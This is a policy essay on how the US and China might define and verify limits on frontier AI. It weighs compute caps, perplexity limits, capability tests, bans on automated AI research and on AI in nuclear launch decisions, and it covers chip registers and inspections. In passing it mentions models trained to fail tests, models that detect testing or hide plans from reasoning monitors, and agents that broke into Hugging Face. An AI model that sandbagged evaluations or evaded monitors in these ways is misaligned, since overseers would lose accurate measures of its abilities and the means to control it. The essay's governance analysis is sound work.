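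Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. We would learn little from another promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, since both leaders have already made one. If either offered to hold back his country's most capable civilian models, even for a few months and only if the other did the same, it would be the first sign that a superpower feared its own AI more than falling behind.

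## Can a limit on AI be defined and checked?

If Trump or Xi offered to hold back his country's most capable models, the two governments would first have to agree which models those were. The treaties on Antarctica and space could define their limits by a latitude and an orbit. AI has no such natural boundary, so people have proposed limits on several things.

| Limit on | What it forbids | What it still allows | Main way round it |
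|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Training a model with more than a set number of operations | Smaller models, and any use of existing ones | Better algorithms, or copying a larger model |
| Perplexity | Training a model that predicts text better than a set score | Later training that improves other skills | Making the score look worse, or relying on later training |
| Measured ability | Building or releasing a model that scores too high on tests | Any model below that score | Training the model to do badly on tests |
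| Recursive self-improvement | Letting AI do the research that produces more capable AI | The same research by people | Putting people nominally in charge |
| Nuclear launch | Letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons | Nearly everything else, including AI advice | A person who approves whatever the AI recommends |

### A cap on training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anyone who knows how many chips a company has, how fast they are and how long they will run can estimate it before training starts. A government could therefore apply a cap before the forbidden model exists. Compute has already served as a threshold for extra duties, though not as a cap. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and the Biden administration set it at 10^26.

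Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes why this once worked well. When European officials drafted the act, pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 90 to 99 per cent of the total compute, and more pretraining reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now rely much more on other methods, such as training on text written by other models and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Existing rules often don't count this work. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned that governments were writing laws around pretraining just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer.

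A bigger problem is that algorithms keep improving. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that they become about six times more efficient each year. If so, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need a sixth of that in a year and a thirty-sixth in two years:

10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a cap fixed at 10^26 operations would in two years allow a model that would take 3.6 × 10^27 operations to train today. To keep the same models out of reach, governments would have to lower the cap by about 14 per cent every month. The sixfold estimate is uncertain, but a lower rate would only delay the problem. If efficiency tripled each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would need only 1.1 × 10^25 in two years.

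A cap of 10^26 would already be too loose to stop some of the leading models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used less, and many had used far less.

Treaty parties could agree in advance to lower the cap on a schedule, or let a technical committee adjust it. Either would be unusual in arms control, where parties normally renegotiate to change a limit. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear weapons changed over decades, while AI may have advanced before negotiators finish.

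### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity as a measure that stays equally strict as algorithms improve. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has never seen, and lower is better. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it always gives the right token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, the same as for a guess between two equally likely options. If that probability is always one tenth, its perplexity is 10. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss.

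overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's own published scores. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know which ones.

OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki expects current methods of checking models to work less well as the models improve.

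Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute as the measure for a limit because it reflects gains in efficiency. If a company finds a more efficient algorithm, its model gets a better score and reaches the limit sooner. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in reactions collected in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Tenobrus doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

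Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included the company's loss figures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, sets out these drawbacks with figures.

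The first drawback is that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic's general capability score is 127 for GPT-4o and 142.5 for o1. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. They would give up almost nothing by doing this. His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for its models and says there is evidence that faulty environments contributed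 to some recent incidents.

OpenAI's figures support the first objection. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit adopted now would restrict progress more than it would have in those years.

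In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under such a limit. He compared reasoning models that anyone can download and that have the same perplexity. Their capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading companies' models follow the same pattern, which Ivanov is not sure they do, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect might be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would spend more on everything else.

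A simpler technical difficulty in comparing companies is that their models divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim points out, so each token is easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.80. That gap is more than twice as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could easily prepare a shared set of texts for testing every company's models.

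Larsen and colleagues take cheating more seriously, and give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite and it complies with every limit, though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones, so auditors would have to read the company's training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little more to bring out skills the company had hidden.

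Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies under a limit could keep discovering better algorithms without using them. A company could then use several years of discoveries at once if the limit rose or the company broke it. They would still accept a perplexity limit, because it would gain time and could lead to better rules. Kaplan's objections don't really contradict this, since Pachocki asked for "other measurements" as well. The two companies disagree mainly about how much to rely on perplexity.

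### A cap on measured ability

Kaplan also wants to track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear than compute or perplexity. For example, a test of whether a model can hide its plans from a monitor measures part of the danger directly.

But a developer can only measure these abilities once the model exists. By then the model has crossed the limit, and someone may have copied or stolen it. Developers could test at intervals during training and stop early, though abilities that appear suddenly might still surprise them.

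It is also unclear what number to set as the limit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, compares Epoch AI's capability index to IQ. The index can rank models, but a 15-point rise may not mean the same thing at different places on the scale. Negotiators could agree that a model scoring 160 is more capable than one scoring 150 without knowing whether the extra 10 points make it dangerous.

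Developers could also cheat by training a model to fail particular tests. Even an honest developer may get a misleading result, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Pachocki expects this problem to get worse.

Governments could instead require tests without setting a score that no model may reach. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on AI policy along with a legislative proposal on testing the most capable models. A testing law is easier to agree on than a cap, but somebody still has to decide which results are bad enough to stop a release.

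### A ban on recursive self-improvement

A ban on recursive self-improvement would target the process that could make AI advance too fast for people to follow. Companies could still sell their models, and human researchers could still improve them. But it is hard to define where the banned activity begins, because researchers already use AI in their work. Altman and Pachocki expect AI systems to do a significant share of OpenAI's research by March 2028, "in tandem" with its staff, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

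Suppose an AI system proposes a hundred experiments, writes the code, runs them and explains the results, and a researcher approves each step. A strict ban would forbid this, along with much of what AI companies already do. Kaplan's version is narrower, since he wants to avoid recursive self-improvement "without human oversight". A company could meet that condition by employing someone to approve everything, even if that person no longer understood the work.

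The ban would also have to rest on uncertain evidence. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a think-tank report, finds good evidence that AI research is rapidly becoming automated, but much less agreement on how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. It still recommends some preparation, partly because a backlash might otherwise produce badly designed measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

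Governments might find it easier to restrict the chips that automated researchers need. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause during which companies would have to use all their computing power to run existing models. That wording alone would still allow automated research, because an AI agent that designs a better training method is also an existing model. The rule would therefore have to require companies to run models for outside customers and bar them from setting up a friendly customer to do their research for them.

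### Keeping AI away from nuclear launch

Bans on particular military uses are much easier to state. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A treaty could make that binding and leave companies, laboratories and nearly all military AI unaffected. Fujimoto and Benz also describe proposals by Simmons-Edler and colleagues to ban weapons that act independently of people, and to agree on how much autonomy other weapons may have.

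A government could technically comply with a nuclear rule while giving AI most of the influence over the decision. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a president might have only minutes to respond to a warning. If AI had sorted the radar data, judged the attack real and recommended one response, the president would have little basis to disagree. A better rule would also cover the warning system, for example by requiring officers to confirm an attack using sensors that do not depend on AI.

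Such a rule would be hard to check because nuclear command systems are among a government's most closely guarded secrets, and a government could change the software after inspectors left. Most governments would gain little by cheating, but one that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack might gain more. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter in the 1980s because of this fear, though it left the final decision to a small crew.

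This ban has the best chance of success because it requires so little, but it would do little about the dangers that worry AI researchers most. For example, it would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

### How governments could check

Most proposals for checking an AI agreement begin with chips, because they are physical objects and a limit on large training runs would depend on them. Some researchers have drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and check how they were used. The agreement would also ban research that led towards superintelligence or made compliance harder to verify.

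A rough calculation shows how large a site inspectors would be looking for. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would need about 29,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip used 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site would draw 40 megawatts, as much as more than 30,000 American homes. If efficiency then rose sixfold a year for two years, training the same model would take only about 800 chips and just over one megawatt, and could be done in an ordinary commercial building.

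The first tool is a chip register, which would record the owner and location of each advanced chip from manufacture to destruction. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to check and outlines two approaches. Governments could control the movement of chips, or manufacturers could design chips that help with monitoring. A chip might, for example, report its location or be unable to work in a large group without a licence. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) combine such features with tracking and legal rules in a "Compute Pause Button", meant to let governments stop dangerous training everywhere.

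A register would be most reliable for new chips, because companies and governments have already bought millions without these features. China is also developing its own chips. American export controls are the closest thing to a trial of a register, and smugglers have evaded them.

Inspectors could also visit data centres, count the chips and examine records of what the chips had been used for. To check that a record was genuine, they might repeat a small part of the training and see whether they got the same result. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes two precedents. Under the START I treaty on nuclear weapons, which took effect in 1994, American and Russian inspectors could stay at certain sites around the clock and search any vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country cannot refuse an inspection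 called at 12 hours' notice. But a data centre operator can stop a program and delete its files in minutes, well within that notice period.

Power monitoring could help find undeclared sites. Satellites can detect large buildings, power lines and waste heat, and electricity companies know who their biggest customers are. But a power meter can't show whether chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Reinforcement learning makes the two even harder to tell apart, because much of it consists of running a model repeatedly on practice tasks.

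Insiders might reveal what the instruments missed. Defectors exposed the Soviet germ programme, and an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. An AI treaty could protect employees who report violations and pay them rewards. A secret project would currently need many skilled researchers, any of whom might talk. Governments may need this check most when AI does more of the research, but it may be weaker then because fewer people will have to know about a secret project.

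Governments have used some of these methods for decades, but on other weapons. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors in the 1980s and 1990s measured neutrons to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Experts from either side could repeat the measurement and agree on the result. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI model is dangerous. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but not yet well enough to settle an argument between rival governments.

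Tests of ways to verify limits on AI are at an early stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a growing field that is building components and pilot systems. One aim is to let a company prove that certain chips are only running models, not training them. No two governments have yet agreed to limit AI training, so none of these systems has been tested against a government trying to cheat on such an agreement. Existing commitments are weaker. In September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that relies on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

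### Antarctica, space or biology?

A limit on large training runs would currently resemble the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, because rivals would probably notice a big violation. A limit on algorithms research would be more like the Biological Weapons Convention, because forbidden work looks like permitted work. The Antarctic Treaty is the most hopeful comparison, but it is the least likely to apply to AI.

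Inspections like those in Antarctica might work for AI because a large data centre, like a polar base, takes years to build, needs constant supplies and cannot move. There are few enough of the largest ones for inspectors to visit them all. Wasil and colleagues expect countries to accept more openness when they think the danger is greater, and under START I rivals admitted inspectors to places that mattered to them. If American and Chinese leaders came to fear superintelligence more than the loss of secrets, they might allow visits anywhere at any time. But foreign inspectors would be much harder to accept at a data centre than at a polar station, which held few secrets, because a data centre may hold military work, customers' private data and the model itself, which a thief could copy.

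The United States accepted a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit that it could not fully check, because a few hidden bombs would have gained the Soviet Union little. The same could be true of AI while the best models need tens of thousands of chips. A country that secretly trained a much smaller model would remain behind, and its rival could watch for anything larger by satellite. But American officials would have reason to doubt how much they could see. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* lists whether China could be hiding large data centres among the questions a government would face before slowing down. A country could also catch up without a long training run by stealing the leading model. The comparison with space weakens each year as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. Once 800 chips are enough, a small violation may be as useful as a large one.

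AI is comparable to biology because in both fields the same people and equipment can do lawful and unlawful work. A vaccine factory can grow anthrax, and a data centre that serves customers can also train a forbidden model. AI may be even harder to inspect, because a germ weapons programme eventually has to make and store something, while a better algorithm may be a few pages of code. Researchers can test that code on a small model that no cap forbids. A government could therefore obey a limit on large training runs for years while its researchers worked out how to exceed it within weeks.
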